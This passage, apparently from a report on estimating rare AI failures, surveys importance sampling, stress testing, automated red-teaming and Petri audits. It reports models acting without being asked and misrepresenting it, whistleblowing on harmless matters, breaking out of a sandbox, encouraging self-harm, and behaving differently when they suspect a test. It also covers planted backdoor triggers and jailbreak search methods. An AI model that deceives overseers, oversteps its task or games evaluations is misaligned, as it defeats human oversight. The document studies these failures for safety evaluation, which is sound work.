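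Using only the ten highest scores makes the line sensitive to chance. If the riskiest query in the invented test had failed three times in 100,000 instead of ten, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 370. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the range Jones and colleagues claim for their forecasts. Their suggestion that a forecast for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot therefore seems too optimistic.

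The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Replaying real conversations would give a developer a sample close to ordinary use, at least until users change what they ask. But real attackers adapt to the model, while the simulated attackers in these experiments wrote all their queries in advance from one set of instructions. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, add that the regular growth may reflect how harmful the prompts in a dataset are more than how one model's answers vary. If so, a line fitted to one dataset may be useless for another.

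### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The forecast depends on good estimates of *e* for the test queries, and these are expensive when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a different source, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the difference. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model under test gives answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the substitute, called the proposal, gives it. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. From *k* answers drawn from the proposal,

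estimate of *e* = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*y*) · *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*).

The ratio *p*/*q* is the answer's weight, so an answer that the proposal gives 1,000 times as often as the real model has a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives an outdated maximum dose in one answer in 100,000. The evaluator alters a copy of the model so that it gives that dose in 20% of answers, and samples 1,000 answers from the copy. About 200 contain the outdated dose, and each gets a weight of 0.00001/0.2, or 0.00005. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the right rate, one in 100,000. The margin of error is about 12% either way. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take about 25 million answers.

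Suppose the chatbot also misplaces a decimal point in nine answers in 100,000, and the altered copy does so only once in a million. The true error rate is now one in 10,000. But the evaluator's 1,000 answers have a 99.9% chance of containing no misplaced decimal point, so she will almost certainly report one in 100,000 again, with the same narrow margin of error. Her estimate is a tenth of the true rate, and she can't tell this from her sample. If such an answer does turn up, which has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, it has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 9%. Over endless repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, but any single estimate is almost certain to be far off.

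The choice of proposal therefore matters a lot. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to build one from the model under test by partly suppressing the internal activity linked to refusal. Too little suppression leaves failures rare, while too much produces answers the real model would hardly ever give. The researchers reduced this mismatch by blending the altered model with the original, or by switching to the original partway through an answer. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real model, and they used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that came closest to it. Blending also ensures that the proposal can produce every answer the original can, which the formula requires. Meeting that requirement doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a sample of ordinary size, as the altered pharmacy chatbot,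 which also met it, shows.

For most requests, 1,000 weighted answers gave about the same result as 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, on 20 leading questions for each. But the comparison could only include requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained at least one failure. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check those.

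Small changes in wording had large effects. Another language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective, and some rewrites changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. In 100 tries, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests, but to 61% when the researchers used the rewrite with the highest estimate for each. An elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact wording and is a poor guide to the risk across everyone who asks for the same thing.

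The researchers also tested whether their estimates could predict the risk of queries they had not used. They randomly split the 7,725 rewrites into an evaluation set (30%) and a "deployment" set (70%). If *F*(*t*) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most *t*, then

chance that the worst of *n* new queries exceeds *t* = 1 − *F*(*t*)ⁿ.

The predictions matched the deployment set well. However, with 25 rewrites of each request and a random split, nearly every request had rewrites in both sets, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also takes *F* directly from the evaluation set without fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one already seen. The test supports the estimates of *e*, but it is much easier than forecasting a deployment 100 times larger.

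Pernice and Aranguri estimate rare failure rates by extrapolation, without reweighting. They blended a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, with an abliterated copy (one modified to remove refusals) in varying proportions. As the blend moved towards the original, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly along a straight line. They measured the rate in blends where failures were common and extended the line to the original model. They then tested whether the method could identify which prompts with no harmful answer in 100 tries would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. It matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and did better than importance sampling.

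That comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the importance sampling used the fully abliterated copy as its proposal, without the tuning described in the April paper. Sorting prompts into two groups is also easier than estimating a rate. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's cooperation for most leading models.

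### Estimating from inside the model

A model can also fail rarely because the inputs that trigger the failure are rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolated this problem, which they call low-probability estimation. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so each input either produces the failure or doesn't, and *e* is always 0 or 1. Given a precisely defined distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate how often the model's next token will be a particular rare one. This stands in for a harmful output and has the advantage that researchers can find the true answer by brute force. They ran about four billion random inputs through each of three small models, with one, two and four layers. (Large language models have dozens.)

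Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling on inputs, searches for inputs that produce the target token, then weights each one by how probable it was under the original distribution. The second, activation extrapolation, needs no input that produces the token. Its main version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts vary independently.

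Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton also describe a case where importance sampling would fail. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input (a code that can't feasibly be reversed), finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible. But the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

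Later work on the same models is less favourable to importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the search often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros, but nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Activation extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

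Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which estimates the probability of a failure in stages. A one-in-a-million chance, for example, can be broken into six successive chances of one in ten. At each stage, the program keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes randomly varied copies of them, and estimates what share would pass the next threshold. It then multiplies the shares to get the final probability.

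Whether this is better than activation extrapolation depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability *r* and an estimate *s*, Parulekar and Liu score the error as

loss = ∫ (*t* − *r*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, from *r* to *s*.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 1.5, the loss penalizes a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate about equally. With α = 2, it penalizes the underestimate almost five times as much as the overestimate. The staged method did best at α = 1.5 on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. At α = 2, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it for the same reason.

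These results fall well short of a safety test because the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and the "failure" was a single token. The activations the staged method finds may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say the estimates do not certify a model as safe.

The most ambitious approach works from the network's weights without running any inputs through it. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the statistics of the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes them, tracking averages, correlations and some higher-order patterns. With enough computing power for 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. Their method had an error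 of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower. But these were simple networks with random weights. Training adds structure that the method doesn't account for, and the researchers list trained and deliberately tampered networks as open problems.

### A separate cluster of failures

A model may behave well on every ordinary query and fail only in response to a particular signal. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Someone might also plant such a trigger during training, for example a phrase that makes a coding assistant insert a security hole.

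Suppose one query in a million contains the trigger and always produces the failure. If *S*₀ is the tail for all other queries and *c* is the share with the trigger, the true tail is

*S*(ψ) = (1 − *c*) · *S*₀(ψ) + *c*.

While *S*₀ is much larger than *c*, the second term makes no visible difference. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the fitted line is the same whether or not the model has one. In the invented example, the line predicts that the worst of a million queries will fail about 6.5% of the time. If the model has the trigger, those million queries will probably include one that fails every time, and a billion queries would include about 1,000. Checking the forecast against a larger sample might not reveal the error, because even 90,000 queries, the most that Jones and colleagues used for their forecasts of the worst query, would have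 only a 9% chance of including the trigger.

The problem can arise without sabotage. The pharmacy chatbot that fails only on weights in stones has a cluster of the same kind. The developer cannot detect it from queries in pounds or kilograms, however precisely they estimate those queries' elicitation probabilities.

Better estimates of *e* for known queries can't solve this. If a query lacks the trigger, its elicitation probability may be tiny, and importance sampling over answers will correctly estimate it as tiny. Importance sampling over inputs could in principle find the trigger, but if the trigger works like a password, the search may have no partial successes to guide it, as with the hash. This is one reason the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores methods that don't depend on finding a bad input. The Center is especially concerned about deceptive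 alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but would pursue other aims once it had the chance.

The objection still applies to methods based on activations. Those tested so far fit a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, and a trigger may produce a pattern that ordinary inputs never do. Even where no trigger was involved, Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail of this distribution. Reading the weights is more promising, since a planted trigger must be encoded in them. But Wu and colleagues expect that analyzing a tampered network would require access to the tampering process, which an attacker is unlikely to provide.

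Tail forecasts remain useful for failures that vary gradually, such as a refusal that weakens as the wording changes. A developer who publishes such a forecast could add an upper limit on the size of any cluster of failures the test might have missed. If 1,000 randomly drawn queries reveal no such cluster, one could still make up as much as 0.3% of all queries by the rule of three, or three million in a billion. Estimating the known tail more precisely does not lower that limit.

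## Searching for inputs that trigger a known kind of failure

A random sample of queries will rarely include one from a parent who gives a child's weight in stones. But a tester who suspects that the pharmacy's chatbot gets some doses wrong can search for such queries directly. Because she can recognise a wrong dose, she can vary the child's age, the brand and the unit of weight, and follow up whatever makes the answers worse. She is looking for realistic inputs that make a known failure likely. In the sum for the failure rate, Σ *p*(*x*) · *e*(*x*), these are queries *x* with a high elicitation probability *e*(*x*).

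Suppose a tester discovers that queries giving a weight in stones always produce a wrong dose. The developer can now reproduce the failure and fix it, but the tester hasn't learned *p*(*x*), the share of queries that are like this. Her search could have gone the same way whether that share was one in 200 or one in 200,000. Random sampling gives a failure rate, or at least an upper limit on it, but may never produce an example. A few methods provide both an example and a rate by tracking how probable each input was before the search favoured it.

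### Aircraft and cars

A simulator can make almost any vehicle crash. If an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment, even a perfect driver will hit it, and engineers learn little from that. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most likely way to reach a failure. At each step of a simulation, their program chooses the disturbances, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles, and a probability model gives the likelihood of each choice. Among all sequences that end in a failure, the program looks for the one with the highest value of

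log-likelihood = Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation. It improves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

Suppose two aircraft can come dangerously close if one pilot suddenly dives, which has a probability of one in a billion, or if pilots react slightly late three times in a row, where each delay has a probability of one in 100. All three delays have a probability of one in a million, so the program should return the delays, which an engineer can do more about.

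Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of impending collisions. They searched for near-collisions involving two or three aircraft and reported the results to the development team, to guide the design and help assess its risks. They also ran the new system alongside its predecessor and searched for encounters in which only the new one failed. A chatbot developer could search the same way for prompts that an updated model handles worse than the previous version.

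The probability of the most likely failure can be far lower than the overall failure rate. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a billion, a thousand others may be almost as likely, which would bring the total risk close to one in a million. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that no failure exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing* contrasts such searches with formal verification, which can prove this, but only for systems small or simplified enough to check exhaustively.

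A later paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), applied the method to self-driving cars. It replaced the original search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. The new algorithm found more probable failures with less computation.

### Learning from weaker agents

Trial and error is a poor way to find failures when nearly every trial has the same result. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this problem with two simulated agents, a racing car that should not hit the wall and a humanoid robot that should not fall over. A typical trained robot fell once in 110,000 runs, so a program searching for falls would have had almost no examples to learn from.

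The researchers solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often during training. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent only from the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind.

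| Agent | Runs to first failure, random testing | Runs to first failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid robot | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the robot, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more runs than the robot's entire training took.

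Uesato and colleagues also estimated failure rates, using importance weights to correct for oversampling dangerous starting positions. The reduction in runs was much smaller than when searching for a single failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the robot. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to account for all the ways of failing, including those the network rates as safe.

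Even so, the estimates were good enough to help choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the robot, 36 never fell during ordinary testing, so that testing could not rank them. The guided estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing would have selected.

A simpler search replayed the starting positions from which the agent had failed during training. This often worked for the robots, but one of the five had learned to handle all of those positions and still fell from others.

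The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the stronger agent's failures. That is plausible for a robot losing its balance, but it did not hold for OpenAI's long-running model, which broke out of a sandbox where earlier models had given up.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used guided testing on a real car. They trained simulated drivers on data from real traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, leaving uneventful driving out of the training. They then ran an automated car on physical test tracks, surrounded by this simulated traffic. They corrected for how often the manoeuvres occur naturally, so they could still estimate the crash rate, and did so 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving.

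### Models that write prompts

A prompt can be any text, whereas a driving simulator has a limited set of things to vary. Most random text is gibberish, so researchers usually have another language model write the prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call this second model an investigator model and combine three ways of training it.

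The investigator first learns to work backwards from a response to a prompt that might have produced it. Given an unwanted response, it can then suggest a suitable prompt. Next, the investigator proposes prompts and receives a higher reward for those that make the target model more likely to give the unwanted response. This feedback adapts the investigator to the model under test, but if one kind of prompt works, the investigator can earn the full reward by repeating it. In a search for wrong doses, for example, a thousand queries about weights in stones would earn high rewards even though they all reveal the same fault. The third stage of training therefore runs in rounds, and each round favours prompts unlike those from earlier rounds.

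The investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench and drew out false statements 85% of the time. The second figure measures how well the investigators chose their prompts, not how often the target model gives ordinary users false answers. As Kaur showed for red teams in general, we can learn little about a model's safety from a high success rate unless the same search would usually fail against a safer model.

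Some searches on language models also estimate a failure rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) looks for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly. It tested ten open models for both faults and two leading commercial models for excessive length only. Like Parulekar and Liu's method, it estimates the rate in stages, each focusing on the worst tenth of the previous stage's prompts. This suits faults that come in degrees, because a somewhat overlong answer shows that the search is getting closer. Uesato and colleagues had ruled out staged methods for their agents because a robot's fall has no such degrees.

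### A reward for failures that never appear

Harmful advice is often too rare to guide a search. If none of an investigator's prompts produces any, the prompts all get a reward of zero, and the investigator can't learn which came closest.

In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce rewards its investigator models using the propensity bound (PRBO), a calculated lower limit on how likely a model is to show a given behaviour. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the bound as using responses from a modified model that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusting for how likely the original model would have been to give them.

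This resembles importance sampling, but it averages logarithms. In the simplest case, the substitute model produces only failures. With *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) again standing for the probabilities of response *y* under the original model and the substitute,

ln *e*(*x*) ≥ average of ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] over the substitute's responses.

The inequality holds for two reasons. The average of *p*/*q* itself can't exceed *e*(*x*), because it adds up the original model's probabilities for failures only. And the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality).

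Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot can give an outdated dose in only two wordings, one with a probability of one in 10,000 and the other with a probability of one in a million. The true elicitation probability is their sum, about one in 9,900. If the substitute uses each wording half the time, the ratios of the chatbot's probability to the substitute's are 0.0002 and 0.000002. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios and converting back gives a lower limit of one in 50,000. If the substitute used the first wording 100 times as often as the second, as the chatbot does, the limit would equal the true value.

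Even a loose lower bound can guide a search. If a change to the prompt makes both wordings ten times as likely, the bound also rises tenfold, even though a dozen sampled answers would probably include no failures before or after the change. Apart from sampling noise and scoring errors, the bound can't overstate the risk, so a high value shows that a prompt is dangerous. A dangerous prompt can still get a low value if the substitute was badly chosen.

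Transluce's bound also accounts for how strongly a response fits a written description of the behaviour. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, the investigators tested open models in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found previously unknown problems, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. In one case, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user asking what to do, and Qwen told the user to injure himself.

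The bound applies to a given prompt and doesn't measure how often people would write one like it. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, says that these techniques do not show how likely the situations they find are in the real world. She suggests measuring the behaviour in real user data where available, and building realistic simulated users where it isn't.

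### A catalogue of odd behaviour

By July 2026 Transluce had collected failures on a much larger scale. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched six recent open models for unwanted responses to a single message and found more than 1,300 prompt patterns that trigger them. One model made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about cleaning grout. Another answered an English question about an ethical dilemma in Russian. A third told a user with heavy medical bills to end his life to spare his family the expense, and then listed crisis hotlines.

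After finding each pattern, the researchers sampled many more responses to measure how often the behaviour occurred. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly every time. These failures are not especially rare once someone has written the right prompt. If ordinary tests miss them, it is probably because those tests don't contain such prompts.

The catalogue is useful as a list of faults to investigate, especially for companies that build products on these models. It can't be used to rank models by safety, because a model with more entries may just have been easier to search, and the 1,300 patterns are not a meaningful share of any total.

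### People who keep trying

People also search for failures, and competitions let thousands of them do it at once. Gray Swan ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which participants tried to get AI models to break their rules. It lists these totals:

| Count | Total |
|---|---|
| Participants | 4,508 |
| Participants with at least one success | 1,179 |
| Attempts (messages sent) | 5.7 million |
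| Successes | 157,308 |
| Successes per attempt | 2.8% |
| Models tested | 26 |

Among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. Even GPT-6.1 Terra failed about once in every 330 attempts. That rate is reassuring about a casual user who tries once, but much less so about an attacker who has time to try hundreds of times.

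Nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged 133 successes each. Some people probably gave up after a few messages, but skill must have mattered too, and anyone who found an attack that worked could reuse it. The messages are therefore far from independent trials, and the same models could have had quite different attack success rates with different participants or prizes. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates, provided that people of similar skill attacked each one.

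Gray Swan's private benchmarks draw on attacks from its competitions, so they better cover the methods attackers actually use, at least until those methods change.

### The same scenarios, fixed and adaptive

Adaptive searches and fixed tests usually differ in their topics, models and scorers, which makes it hard to tell how much the adaptive search adds. *BLOOM-WILT*, a 2026 study, held most of these constant. It builds on Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A user names a behaviour, and the tool invents scenarios, holds a conversation with the model in each and scores the result.

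The study generated 100 scenarios about self-harm and tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on all of them. In each conversation, another model played the user for three turns. A judge then rated how strongly Qwen had encouraged self-harm on a scale from 0 to 10, and the study converted this score to a percentage.

| How each scenario was tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| One conversation | 23.5% |
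| Several conversations, keeping the worst | 51.0% |
| Several conversations, changing strategy in light of earlier scores | 66.2% |

The tests in the last two rows used the same amount of computation, so adapting the strategy added about 15 points. Repeating the fixed test had already added more than 27, so a developer without an adaptive search could get much of the benefit that way. Part of both gains may be an artefact, because if the judge's scores contain some random error, keeping the worst of several conversations also keeps the most exaggerated scores.

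Some search methods did worse than repeating conversations at equal cost. Two that searched for text to add to the user's message scored 31.7% and 33.5%, compared with 51.0% for repetition.

The study's full method reached 100%, but it also altered how Qwen chose its words, pushing it towards the behaviour. According to the study, the words remained plausible by the unaltered model's own probabilities, but a series of individually plausible words can lead to an answer that the model would almost never reach unaided. The 66.2% figure is better evidence of what a persistent user might encounter.

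The full method scored higher than the baseline in 30 of 32 comparisons across four models and eight behaviours, and it changed which models looked safest. All four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the gains may not be the same size on those.

### Contrived inputs, lenient judges and narrow goals

A fair criticism of guided search is that real users might never send the prompts it finds. The user who asked about grout described herself as "a total mess" and "getting so dirty", which reads as though the search was steering towards innuendo. A real person could easily write this, but few would. *BLOOM-WILT* acknowledges that its scenarios are sometimes contrived, and that a capable model might recognise them as a test and behave differently.

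Whether it matters that a prompt looks unnatural depends on who might cause the harm. An attacker doesn't care how natural a prompt looks, so a strange one that works reliably is a vulnerability. For accidental failures, the searcher needs some measure of how plausible an input is. Adaptive stress testing includes such a measure in its objective, and Uesato and colleagues used only starting positions drawn from the ordinary distribution. Nobody has an equally good probability model for everything people might type. A developer can partly compensate for the lack of such a model by searching its own chat logs for queries that resemble the prompt.

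A judge's scoring errors distort the results of a search more than those of a random sample, because a program that looks for high scores will find the judge's mistakes as readily as the model's. For example, Transluce's first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Such advice would hardly affect the overall rate in a random sample, but it can become the main result of a search because it is much easier to get a model to recommend ice than self-injury.

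Chowdhury and colleagues dealt with this by having people check the search's findings. Whenever the judge and a person disagreed, another model revised the scoring rules, and this was repeated until their verdicts consistently matched. This is more useful than checking a random sample of responses because it tests the judge on the cases that the search exploits. One weakness is that the judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models under test, so it scored its own responses. Simulated driving avoids these problems because the simulator records whether the car hit the wall.

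A search ignores failures that its objective doesn't reward, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. If the tester at the pharmacy looks for wrong doses, she could run a million queries without noticing that the chatbot sometimes reveals another customer's prescriptions. *WeirdChat* covers only replies to a single message, so it can't contain a failure that develops over an hour of conversation. *BLOOM-WILT* acknowledges that it won't test scenarios its auditing model can't come up with.

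Transluce's later work on suicide risk shows how the choice of what to search for can matter even within one subject. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the lab simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. But most still helped too readily with related tasks, such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A search that rewarded only explicit encouragement would have recorded the improvement and missed the remaining problem.

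A search with the right objective can also miss a failure because nothing guides it there, as with a planted trigger that works like a password. The Alignment Research Center adds that some users will try inputs the developer's search never considered, and that attackers may search with more resources than the developer had. Kaur thinks the most important open question about the limits she calculated is how well adaptive methods perform on very rare harms.

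## Looking for kinds of failure nobody has listed

An auditor looking for unlisted kinds of failure in the pharmacy's chatbot can't define them in advance, as a tester searching for wrong doses can. Without a definition, no program can measure which prompts are getting closer to a failure, so she has to read what the chatbot did and notice that something is wrong. Whether she finds a failure depends on what she knows about pharmacies and their customers, as well as on how many conversations she runs.

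OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment. It uses fixed evaluations to measure "known risks" and adversarial auditing to stress-test a model's alignment. In practice the two overlap, because an auditor always starts with some suspicions.

### From a vague idea to a confirmed failure

The auditor's starting ideas can be vague, for example "a relative collects someone else's medicine". She or a program turns each idea into several scenarios, varying who the relative is, how rushed they are, and whether the chatbot can look up records. In one, a woman picks up her father's tablets and asks whether he can also take ibuprofen. The chatbot opens his record and warns her that ibuprofen can interact with his lithium. The medical advice is correct, so a scorer that checks for wrong doses would pass it. A reader asked to look for other problems too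 might notice that the chatbot told the woman about a drug she hadn't known her father took.

Suppose the reader leaves 60 remarks on 400 conversations. Many describe the same thing in different words, so someone has to group them. Perhaps 14 concern private information, 20 concern excessive apologies, and the rest are one-offs. Someone then investigates the groups, for example by rerunning the conversations about private information to see whether the behaviour recurs and asking the pharmacy what relatives are allowed to hear. The behaviour is a failure only if the father hadn't signed a consent form, in which case the pharmacy has found a new kind of failure and can start writing test items for it.

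Testers can miss a failure at any stage. They may not think to include relatives, or the scenario may contain no records for the chatbot to open. The reader may be so impressed by the advice about ibuprofen that she misses the disclosure.

An auditor can also start from real conversations instead of invented scenarios, as in OpenAI's replays.

### How Petri works

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates much of this with three language models. The target is the model being tested, the auditor simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with, and the judge reads the result.

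1. A researcher writes a seed, a short instruction in ordinary language that describes a situation or behaviour to explore.
2. The auditor plans a scenario, writes the target's standing instructions and invents tools for it, such as an email account.
3. The target responds. When it calls a tool, the auditor makes up the output, and when it addresses the user, the auditor replies as the user.
4. The auditor adapts to what the target does. It can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
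5. The judge scores the whole transcript on several scales, such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

This search is only partly open-ended, since people write the seeds and choose the scales. But the auditor can follow up on whatever the target does, and the judge scores every transcript on every scale, so an audit that starts from a seed about flattery can also catch the target lying.

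Bloom, the tool on which *BLOOM-WILT* builds, examines one named behaviour in depth, while Petri looks for a broad range of behaviours. Anthropic has since integrated the two tools, which seem to suit different stages of the same investigation. A developer might learn from Petri that an agent sometimes lies about its own actions, then use Bloom to create a hundred situations to find out when it lies.

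### What it found

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds. Average scores for misaligned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about 0.44 for the worst models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reports that Petri found problems in all 14. This is unsurprising after 111 attempts to provoke each one. Anthropic calls the results very provisional and warns that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested complicates comparisons with it.

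The most interesting result was that some models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The auditor had placed the models in fictional organisations, given them routine work such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hidden evidence of the wrongdoing in the files. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models attempted whistleblowing less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the organisation's leaders were not complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious.

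Some AI models tried to report things that were plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. A benchmark that tested only whether a model reports serious crimes would have missed this.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and tested newer models, of which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. People who read the transcripts noticed that Grok 4 would do something nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned. Petri scores unrequested action and deception on separate scales, so it took a reader to see that the two occurred together.

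The averages are a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves, because they depend on the mix of seeds. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for deception on ten seeds that tempt it to lie and zero on all the others. Its average over 111 seeds is 0.072. If none of the 70 new seeds tempts it to lie, the average falls to 0.044, although the model is just as deceptive. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models.

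Even those comparisons rest on less data than they seem to. Anthropic ran each of the 181 seeds with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript. This gives 1,086 scores per model, but the six scores from each seed are far from independent.

### Making the scenarios believable

An auditor that has to invent a whole company makes mistakes, and a model that notices them may suspect a test. Anthropic therefore added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends any that look implausible back to be rewritten. Anthropic also gave the seeds more background so that the auditor had less to invent. Together, the two changes cut Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

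As a side effect of the changes, several models took less unrequested action, apparently because the temptations now came later, among more mundane material, and the models sometimes missed them. A lower score on a more realistic audit can therefore mean that the model didn't notice the temptation it was being tested on.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how realistic audits are. They showed a model an audit and a real session side by side and asked it which was real. The realism win rate is how often the model chose the audit, and it would be 50% if the model couldn't tell them apart. In audits for reward hacking, it was 4.6%. When the auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%, but the audited models hacked about as often as before. This is mildly encouraging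 for the older results, at least for reward hacking.

Better-written user messages did not have the same effect. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to give the auditor a model that writes convincing messages. Single messages became more realistic, but whole audits did not. The evidence suggested that this was because of the harmful scenarios themselves, which auditors can hardly remove altogether, and the unnatural way the conversations unfolded.

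Coding agents allow a more direct remedy. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside the software it would use in deployment, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The target then sees that software's real instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) justifies the focus on coding agents by noting that six of the nine routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report depend largely on what such agents can do.

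The same paper has the target model criticise the auditor's drafts and pick the most realistic one. This roughly tripled the win rate for three of the four models tested and halved their stated awareness, but the win rate stayed below 50%. With the more realistic drafts, concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5.

Longer audits with more branches, using a similar amount of computation, produced more concerning behaviour but less realistic conversations. An auditor looking for leads might reasonably choose these audits and check the leads afterwards. If a model might be behaving well only because it recognises the test, the audits with more realistic conversations are the better choice.

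*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from a real, harmless coding session and has the auditor take over as the user for several turns. The auditor doesn't have to invent the earlier conversation, and several turns can bring out behaviour that a single added request would not. However, the approach needs recordings of real sessions, so it can't cover work that nobody has yet given to an agent.

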